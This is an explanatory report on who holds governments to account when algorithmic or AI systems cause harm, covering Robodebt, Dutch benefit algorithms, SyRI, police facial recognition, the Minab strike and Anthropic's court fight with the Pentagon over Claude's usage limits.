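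The royal commission then uncovered much more evidence, and the claimants reopened the case. They added a claim of misfeasance in public office, alleging that officials misused their powers while knowing that they were acting unlawfully or not caring whether they were. In June 2026 Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, set aside the earlier orders and approved a new settlement with A$475 million in compensation. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone pursued under the scheme. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost to the government of more than A$2.4 billion.

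Individual officials have faced fewer consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people Holmes had referred to the commission. It found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the cabinet proposal and another had intentionally misled the ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. The commission didn't refer the two officials to prosecutors, because important admissions they had made to it aren't admissible in a criminal trial.

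### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch tax officials wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay years of childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. The government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

An algorithm was only part of the cause of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Officials also interpreted the law so strictly that a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs could lose the entire benefit. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019, so for years a parent who appealed was likely to lose.

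Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the Dutch data protection authority's decision to fine the finance minister, describes a model the benefits office used from 2013. The model learned from data which applications were likely to contain errors. Every month it scored all applications on dozens of indicators, such as the number of children, and sent the 100 with the highest scores to staff for a manual check, without determining who had committed fraud.

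From March 2016 to October 2018, one of the indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. Combined with other indicators, not being Dutch could raise an applicant's score. The authority ruled that the indicator was discriminatory. The benefits office had a good reason to know some applicants' nationality, because parents must be Dutch or live in the country lawfully to qualify. But with an indicator for lawful residence, the office could have checked eligibility without penalising foreigners who qualified.

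The model selected 100 applications a month, or only about 3,000 in the period when it used this indicator, so it can't explain most of the harm. Officials also used nationality in their own searches for organised fraud. In 2014, for example, they requested data on everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for benefits since the start of 2013, which produced 6,074 names. Tax officials argued that a shared nationality could be a sign of organised fraud, but the authority found nothing in the results of their searches to support this.

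The fine of November 2021 was €2.75 million: €1 million for the model's indicator, €1 million for the fraud searches and €750,000 for keeping data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities. In April 2022 the authority fined the ministry another €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The list contained data on 270,000 people, according to Techzine's *AP fines Dutch tax administration for ‘unprecedented’ GDPR violation*. DutchNews (2022) explains that this fine was larger because the list went beyond benefits. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that an internal investigation found tax staff had orders to treat people's nationality and appearance as possible signs of fraud.

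These fines show that a regulator can punish a powerful ministry. The state secretary responsible for benefits called the first one "very painful" and said she wouldn't oppose it, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *NL* (2021). But the money came from taxpayers, and both amounts are tiny next to the billions of euros the government has set aside for compensation.

The regulator was also slow, partly because tax officials misinformed it. It received a tip about dual nationality in April 2017. That July, the head of the tax administration told the regulator that the benefits office had no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and didn't use nationality to select people for extra checks. The benefits office admitted only in April 2019 that these statements were wrong or incomplete. The office then missed several deadlines for another request, until the regulator used its legal power to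 demand the information. The regulator took this obstruction into account when it set the fine.

### The court ruling against SyRI

SyRI let Dutch agencies combine their records to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. The records could cover a person's work, taxes, property, housing and debts. The system gave points for suspicious combinations, such as a welfare recipient with undeclared savings, and flagged people whose total passed a threshold. Analysts at the labour inspectorate then removed obvious mistakes and sent the agencies a "risk report" on each remaining person. The agencies could use a report for up to 20 months, and nobody had to tell the person that it existed.

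Civil liberties groups sued the government over SyRI in March 2018, and a trade union federation joined them. The groups suspected that SyRI used self-learning algorithms. The government replied that the system used only "a simple decision tree" but refused to reveal the risk model, saying that people might change their behaviour to avoid detection.

The Hague District Court struck down the rules on SyRI in February 2020 because the system was too secret for anyone to verify that it respected privacy. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges wrote that they couldn't check the government's description of the system. They assumed for the case that SyRI didn't use self-learning, but pointed out that the law would have allowed it. A person couldn't contest a risk report without knowing how the model worked, and nobody could check whether it discriminated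 against poor people or immigrants. The government had used SyRI only in what it considered problem neighbourhoods.

The court also identified a role conflict. A committee advised the minister on whether to approve each SyRI project, but its members came from the agencies that wanted to catch fraudsters, and its advice wasn't binding. The labour inspectorate could sit on the committee, take part in the project and analyse the results. No independent body checked in advance whether a project needed so much personal data.

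In their ruling, the judges accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that the government could use risk profiles with better safeguards. They refused to order the government to publish the risk models or delete the data it had collected. The government didn't appeal, but in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on data sharing between agencies, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

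### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could use a machine-learning model fairly. Its caseworkers chose which welfare applications to investigate further, and the city suspected that their choices weren't always consistent or fair. A model called Smart Check would make the initial selection instead, and a human would still investigate each selected case and make the decision.

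The city's developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that scores each factor separately and adds up the results, so staff could see why an application had a high score. The model used 15 factors, including previous benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal a person's likely ethnic background. They also consulted outside experts and a council that represents benefit recipients. The council opposed the project because it would treat people who needed help as suspects.

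Leaving out nationality didn't prevent bias. The developers found that the first version of the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality and people with a non-Western background more often than others. A model can learn this bias from other factors that differ between groups, or from biased past investigations. The developers reduced the gap by giving some past cases more weight in training and others less.

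In the spring of 2023 the city tested Smart Check for three months on about 1,600 real applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than other applicants. Some of this reversal could have been chance, because a pilot this small contains few wrongly flagged people in each group. But the model also flagged more applications than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with errors. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000 on it.

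The city later gave several versions of the model to journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, who published their investigation in 2025. The pilot shows why a city should test a model on new applications, since the tests on old data had looked good. It doesn't show that a fair model is impossible. Supporters of such models can fairly point out that caseworkers may be just as biased and that their bias is harder to measure.

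### Language models in benefits offices

Benefits agencies have begun to use language models too, so far mostly to help their staff. In 2025 the US Social Security Administration gave its employees a general-purpose chatbot for everyday work. Wired reported that the training video didn't warn them against entering personal information about the public, and the agency apologised for the oversight.

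In 2024 Nevada approved a contract with Google for a system that reads the records of unemployment benefit appeals and drafts a ruling for a human official to review. A language model can write a convincing ruling that misstates the evidence, and an official with a long queue of cases may not notice. This differs from Robodebt, where anyone who saw the formula could work out why a debt was wrong. The White House's testing rules for high-impact AI bind only federal agencies, so safeguards for Nevada's system would have to come from state law or federal unemployment law.

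### Who could make the government stop?

| System | Who exposed the fault | How long it took to stop | Power over the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | government lawyers, recipients and tribunal members | about five years from the first legal warning | the ombudsman could only recommend; the Federal Court could declare debts invalid |
| Dutch use of nationality | parents, their lawyers, journalists and the regulator | the model's indicator ended 18 months after the tip to the regulator, and the searches after 22 months | the regulator could demand documents and impose fines |
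| SyRI | civil liberties groups | almost two years from the lawsuit | the court could strike down the rules |
| Smart Check | the city's own tests | a few months from the start of the pilot | the city could end its own project |

Officials in both the Netherlands and Australia misled an overseer in 2017. The Dutch regulator's power to impose fines didn't guarantee honest answers, but it gave the regulator a way to respond once it learned the truth. The Australian ombudsman raised the legality of income averaging again in 2018, but the Department of Human Services persuaded him to leave it out of his next report.

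The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a legal duty for agency heads and their staff to help the ombudsman with investigations. It also recommended that the government consider giving an existing or new body the power to audit automated decisions, and that agencies make their algorithms available to independent experts. The anti-corruption commission reports that the government has since carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on agencies' responses to the ombudsman.

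An audit would have helped most with SyRI, whose risk model even the judges couldn't see. Robodebt's main flaw was visible from a description of its method, and government lawyers had spotted it before the scheme began. The scheme lacked someone who could act on their advice without approval from the departments that had promised the savings.

The courts could intervene because people knew the government had acted against them. Robodebt's victims received letters demanding money, and Dutch parents lost benefits they depended on. SyRI was more secret, but the government had to announce each project in its official gazette, which gave campaigners something to challenge.

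## Who investigates when police or military AI goes wrong?

The organisation that used the AI usually has the fullest records, and outsiders can rarely make it act on what they find. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent official who oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, had access to records and the power to order changes when he investigated Europol, the EU's police agency. He issued a binding order in 2022, and lawmakers then changed the law. In Britain, judges and a regulator have examined police facial recognition without deciding whether police need it. The US military investigated its own strike on an Iranian school and had published no findings by late November 2026.

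| | Europol's data | Facial recognition in London | The strike on Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigated | an independent EU supervisor | the High Court and the data protection regulator | the US military and a UN mission |
| What they could see | Europol's data and premises | the court mainly considered the written policy; the regulator audited some forces | the military had its own records and staff; the UN mission got no reply from Washington |
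| What they could order | deletion | the court could strike down the policy; the regulator could issue binding notices | the military could discipline its staff; the UN mission could order nothing |
| What followed | lawmakers let Europol keep data | police expanded their use and the government promised a statute | no published findings |

### Europol's data

National police forces send Europol large datasets to analyse. Until 2022 the agency could generally process data only on people with some connection to a crime, such as suspects, witnesses and victims. Europol often couldn't tell who in a large dataset had such a connection until it had analysed the data.

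The European Data Protection Supervisor opened an inquiry on his own initiative and found that Europol had broken the regulation that governs it, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The action brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor* (2023). On January 3, 2022, he ordered Europol to delete data on people with no established link to crime. He gave Europol six months to sort each new dataset and a year to deal with those it already held.

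The case concerned data rather than an AI error. But police need large datasets to build AI tools, and the reform that followed also let Europol use personal data to develop algorithms.

The amended regulation took effect in June 2022, before Europol's year had run out. Its articles 74a and 74b let member states retroactively authorise Europol to process large datasets they had already shared, as eucrim's *General Court* explains. Europol got up to 18 months to sort new datasets, or three years if the supervisor agreed.

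There is a good case that this was legitimate lawmaking. The supervisor's job was to apply the existing law, and elected lawmakers are entitled to change a law when they dislike its results. The European Commission had proposed reforming Europol in December 2020, more than a year before the deletion order. Member states considered the data crucial to their investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing, European Data Protection Supervisor challenges Europol’s new mandate*. Their concern was reasonable, since an investigator may learn only months later that a phone number in a dataset belongs to a suspect. The new law also kept time limits and gave the supervisor a say in the longest ones.

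These arguments are weaker for articles 74a and 74b, which covered data that the supervisor had already ordered Europol to delete. Patrick Breyer, then a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, objected that lawmakers were legalising data that Europol had illegally collected on people not suspected of any crime, including phone and air travel data (Patrick Breyer's *Breyer on Europol lawsuit*). The supervisor argued that the change infringed his independence. Regulators may hesitate to issue unwelcome orders if they expect lawmakers to reverse them.

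The governments that approved the change also had conflicting roles. Their police forces had supplied the data and wanted Europol to keep it, and the new articles let those governments decide whether it could. Lawmakers could have relaxed the rules only for future datasets and left the deletion order in place, but investigators would then have lost material they were using.

The supervisor sued in September 2022. A year later the EU's General Court dismissed the case because it held that the two articles didn't directly affect his legal position, so it didn't decide whether they were lawful. He appealed, and in May 2025 an adviser to the Court of Justice, Advocate General Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona, recommended setting the dismissal aside, according to MLex's *EU data watchdog's appeal on its powers should be admissible* (2025). The opinion doesn't bind the judges. By then, more than three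 years after the deletion order, the courts still hadn't settled whether the supervisor could sue.

### How accurate is police facial recognition?

British police have used live facial recognition for about a decade without a statute written for it. London's Metropolitan Police uses it more than any other force. When its system matches someone to a police watchlist, an officer decides whether to stop them.

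| Deployment | Faces scanned or people passing | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | more than 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| The Met's fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | more than 470,000 | not stated | 173 |
| London rail police trial | more than 500,000 | 1 | none directly |

The first row comes from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) and the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The Croydon figures come from SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the rail trial cost £320,000.

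The Met gives its false alert rate as 0.0003%, which is false alerts divided by faces scanned. Almost nobody who walks past is on a watchlist, so this rate would be tiny even for a fairly poor system. The share of alerts that are wrong would matter more to someone police have just stopped. With 10 false alerts and 962 arrests, that share was probably about 1% or less, which is still low. Neither figure measures how many wanted people the cameras missed.

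Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The Met said that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on the population used for comparison. London's population was 13.5% Black in the 2021 census. If the crowds had the same mix and the system was equally likely to misidentify anyone, the chance of eight or more of ten false alerts involving Black people would be less than 1 in 100,000. Even in a crowd that was 40% Black, the chance would be about 1 in 80.

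This doesn't prove that the software is biased. A false alert happens when a passer-by resembles someone on the watchlist, so a list with many Black people on it could produce the same pattern even with unbiased software. Either way, Black Londoners would face more mistaken stops.

It's also unclear how much facial recognition cameras reduce crime. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) cites a 10.5% fall in crime in the Croydon area against the previous year, and a 21% fall in offences linked to violence against women and girls, but gives no figures for similar areas without cameras. The arrests are better evidence of a benefit, because they included people wanted for rape and kidnap.

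### What the High Court decided

In February 2024 the Met's system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him near London Bridge and asked him to prove who he was. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in court. They argued that it left officers too much freedom over where to use the cameras and whom to look for. In 2020 the Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police for that reason.

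The High Court dismissed the claim in April 2026 in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The judges found that the Met now had clear criteria. Its policy allows live facial recognition only at hotspots for crime or missing people, in protective security operations, and where intelligence suggests a particular person will be present. To find crime hotspots, the Met divides London into hexagons and ranks them by three years of crime data. Hexagons in the top quarter for their policing area qualify, although police also consider operational experience.

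The Met won, but the ruling left several questions undecided. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, points out that the claimants didn't ask the court to decide whether the Met's use of the technology was necessary, and brought no claim under the law that requires public bodies to consider equality. Page attributes these gaps to how the claimants framed their case. The judges refused to admit expert reports on the cameras' reach and effectiveness because they weren't relevant to whether the policy was lawful. They also declined to consider permanent cameras.

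The case also did not test how officers had treated Thompson. The Met adopted the policy in September 2024, more than six months after it stopped him. He said he intended to appeal.

### The regulator and the planned statute

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, can examine how police use facial recognition. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the ICO's August 2026 report on audits of five forces, which found that significant improvements were needed. Local Government Lawyer quotes the regulator's conclusion that "compliance remains inconsistent overall".

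Police forces can accept or reject an audit's recommendations. One of the most significant corrections was Essex Police's own decision to pause its live deployments before the auditors arrived. It did so after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

The regulator does have stronger powers. In October 2026 it gave the Met a reprimand and a legally binding enforcement notice over privacy failings linked to Auror, a crime-reporting platform (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak*). This shows that the regulator can give orders to Britain's largest police force, though the case did not involve live facial recognition.

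On November 4, 2026, the government promised a law specific to facial recognition. The law would require independent tests for bias, and any use would have to be proportionate and based on intelligence. A new watchdog would take over the work of several existing overseers. In extreme cases, it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology.

The Home Office, which is responsible for policing and immigration, will write the law, and it has reasons to want wide powers. It is spending £11 million to triple the number of camera vans available to police. It also plans to use live facial recognition itself for immigration enforcement, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). Kaelynn Narita of the3million, a group that represents EU citizens in Britain, warned that errors in immigration records could lead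 the system to flag people wrongly. Tests wouldn't reveal such errors, because the software could correctly match a face to a record that is wrong.

The Home Office can reasonably argue that it understands policing better than other departments, and that Parliament will have to approve the law. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports that in December 2025 the Home Office also identified bias in the software that police use to search old images in a national database. A replacement should be available to forces in 2027.

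How much the law restrains police will depend on details that the government hasn't settled. Its announced plan would allow live facial recognition when officers believe that wanted people could be in an area, a condition that central London would nearly always meet. William Webster, the government's independent Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks which safeguards Parliament will put in the law itself and which ones ministers will leave to a code of practice. He also asks whether the new watchdog will have enough money and who will judge whether each technology works.

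Police are expanding their use of this technology before those questions are answered. The Met announced in June that it would put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. By November, 100 of its officers were testing handheld devices that can identify people on the street. Big Brother Watch (2026) objects that officers can use the devices to scan people's faces without consent. On November 25 a parliamentary committee opened an inquiry into police technology, including whether it delivers the benefits police expect (Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026)).

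### The strike on Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. A fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Iranian officials gave a total of 156.

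President Trump at first blamed Iran. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, acknowledged that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports, and uses AI to help analysts find and rank possible targets. Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is more than 40 an hour, but planners may have chosen many of the targets weeks earlier, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent checking the school.

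The special reviews in the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive probably didn't apply to Maven, because it proposes targets but doesn't attack them. Its suggestions can still influence whom the military kills.

### The Pentagon's inquiry into itself

The Pentagon opened an inquiry into the Iran school strike in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Pentagon delayed a separate review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. In July, members of Congress demanded the inquiry's findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. By November 26, the Pentagon still hadn't released them, according to Newsweek.

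The military has legitimate reasons for some secrecy, since a full account could reveal how it gathers intelligence or prejudice disciplinary cases. But it has published this kind of inquiry before. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Less than seven months later the military released a redacted report of more than 3,000 pages and announced that it had disciplined 16 people, although it charged none of them with a crime.

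Most of what the public knows about the Minab inquiry comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September 2026, which cited officials involved in the unpublished review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports that the officials named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI as contributing factors. Erfan's headline goes further than these findings, because AI was only one of four factors and the Pentagon has announced no conclusion. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

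Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The denial and the officials' account could both be right. If the military's records still listed the building as a military site, Maven could have worked as designed and still recommended a school as a target. The fault would then lie with whoever failed to update the records, and with anyone who trusted the recommendation without checking it.

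David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is likely, but it leaves open how much the AI influenced that decision. Approving a target after studying recent images is very different from approving it because the software ranked it highly.

Maven reportedly also ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). A developer may therefore be unable to investigate how its model performed in a military operation.

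Several facts about the AI's part remain unknown:

- whether Maven's AI identified the school as a target or only passed on an entry from an older list
- which part of the system was involved, such as image recognition, ranking or a language model
- whether more recent images were available, and whether Maven showed them to analysts
- how long people spent reviewing the target, and what they checked
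- whether analysts working without AI would have made the same mistake

The last of these matters most for deciding what to change. If the old records would have misled anyone, the military mainly needs better records and more people to check them. If analysts skipped checks because they trusted Maven, it also needs limits on how they use the software.

### Could anyone outside the Pentagon find out?

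The UN mission is the main outside investigator. In September it reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, so it worked without the American account of how the military chose the target. It can't compel witnesses or punish anyone. The mission also accused the Iranian government of crimes against humanity, as Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes. That makes it harder to dismiss the mission as partial to Tehran.

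Courts are unlikely to obtain the records. US law generally bars damages claims against the government for injuries in foreign countries or from wartime combat. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court.

Congress has more power because it can subpoena officials and withhold money. But committees normally need a majority to issue a subpoena, so members of the president's party can often prevent one. Officials with access to the inquiry can learn from Minab as they adopt frontier models and revise the rules for autonomous weapons, but voters and outside experts can't check whether they have done so.

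## Can a developer refuse uses that the state wants?

A US developer can refuse to sell AI for uses it objects to, but it may lose far more than the sale. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use the AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. One federal court struck down a designation made under one law, but another court upheld a designation made under a broader law. The Pentagon was the customer, but it responded with a power that Congress created to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage.

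### How the dispute began

The most detailed public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out mostly undisputed facts. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026 the terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce these limits technically, so it depended on the Pentagon to honour the contract.

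For a long time the Pentagon didn't treat the limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and it identified no supply chain risk from the company before March 2026.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial models. The Pentagon asked for an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a model for every purpose the law allows, regardless of the developer's own limits. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put this clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

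Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept its prohibitions on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, and argued that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible. Better models could remove the objection about reliability but would strengthen the legal one.

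Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, complained that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the military call the company in real time to request an exception to its limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports in the court record linked the executive's questions to the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

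On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. He said he would designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused. He also said he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

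### From a contract dispute to a security finding

On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, his statement would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude in its accounting department.

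The formal paperwork followed on March 3. Hegseth relied on section 3252, a military procurement provision from the 2011 defense act, and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The main justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated three days after the public announcements. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

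Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Congress had given the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, exclusive power to review exclusions under the 2018 law. On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in the California case. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation, in an order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

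Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, but the company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it.

### Why did the two courts disagree?

On August 27, Lin struck down the section 3252 designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation made under the 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao in the majority and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting.

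| | California district court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct at issue | sabotage or other subversion | also "manipulating" a product |
| Bad motive | required | not required |
| Free speech | the government retaliated against Anthropic for public criticism | the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
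| Advance notice | the Constitution required it | the Pentagon could give notice afterwards |
| Outcome | designation struck down | designation upheld |

Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin concluded that this refers to covert attacks, and that a company openly insisting on contract terms isn't a saboteur.

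The 2018 law also covers the risk that someone may manipulate a product to "deny" its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes how the majority applied this to Claude, whose behaviour Anthropic shapes when it trains each new version. That behaviour can include refusing tasks the Pentagon wants done. The majority accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252.

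The two courts also emphasised different facts about the technology. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Lin found no evidence for this. Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it. The majority replied that the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", so it would keep needing new versions that Anthropic had trained. Both points can be true, because the Pentagon could reject a new version that refused too much but would then have to keep using an older model.

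According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas also wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing important operations to fail. A military buyer can reasonably avoid that risk even if it is small.

The majority's reading is weak because it is hard to see which developers it would leave out. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Henderson argued that "manipulate" has a narrower meaning because it appears beside words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", which suggest deliberate and deceptive subversion. She didn't think Congress meant the law to cover a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. Frazier (2026),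 in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to different threats.

Both courts accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but they disagreed about whether it needed a security designation to do so. Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules would have let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems with Anthropic's help. The Pentagon answered that these rules wouldn't apply to Claude inside other contractors' products. Lin cited a rule that restricts subcontracts with excluded companies, but it exempts standard commercial products, which might include some versions of Claude. The Pentagon's concern about contractors was therefore reasonable, although Michael's memorandum hadn't mentioned it.

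### Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its speech?

The courts disagreed about free speech even though the same constitutional protection applied in both cases, so the different statutes can't fully explain the disagreement. Lin relied partly on the government's statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memorandum said the risk had grown when the company became "increasingly hostile" through the press. Nobody in the government had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

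Hegseth's ultimatum supports part of each ruling. He offered to drop the threat if Anthropic accepted the clause, which suggests that the refusal mattered more than the criticism. But the ultimatum is also evidence that the Pentagon wasn't mainly worried about sabotage, because signing the clause wouldn't have changed Anthropic's ability to secretly train a model to fail. The government later told Lin that it feared secret changes "regardless of" its contractual rights, but if that was its real concern, Anthropic's signature shouldn't have satisfied it.

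Lin saw another contradiction in the threat to use the Defense Production Act, because the government would have been treating Anthropic as essential to national security rather than a danger to it. This is weaker evidence, because a military can depend on a product and still worry about its supplier. The more it depends on the product, the more an unreliable supplier could hurt it.

The courts may have differed partly because they were reviewing different measures. The D.C. Circuit reviewed the exclusion of one product from military systems. Lin also reviewed the government-wide ban and the order barring contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, which the government admitted no statute authorised. Measures that broad look much more like punishment than the exclusion of a single product does.

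The courts also disagreed about procedure. Anthropic didn't see the reasons for its designation until after it sued. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before being designated, since it could easily have corrected the claim that it controlled deployed models. The D.C. Circuit held that the need for speed justified giving notice afterwards. It also found that any procedural error was harmless, because the Pentagon had sent its materials on March 19, considered Anthropic's response and rejected it on June 3. But officials who have already announced a "final" decision in public have little incentive to reverse it, which weakens the finding of harmless error.

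### What happened after the rulings

The D.C. Circuit's decision keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, and its practical effect on contractors may be wider than its legal scope. Before Lin's final ruling, the Justice Department said the section 3252 designation wouldn't stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A cautious company may find stopping simpler than proving that it never used Claude for military work.

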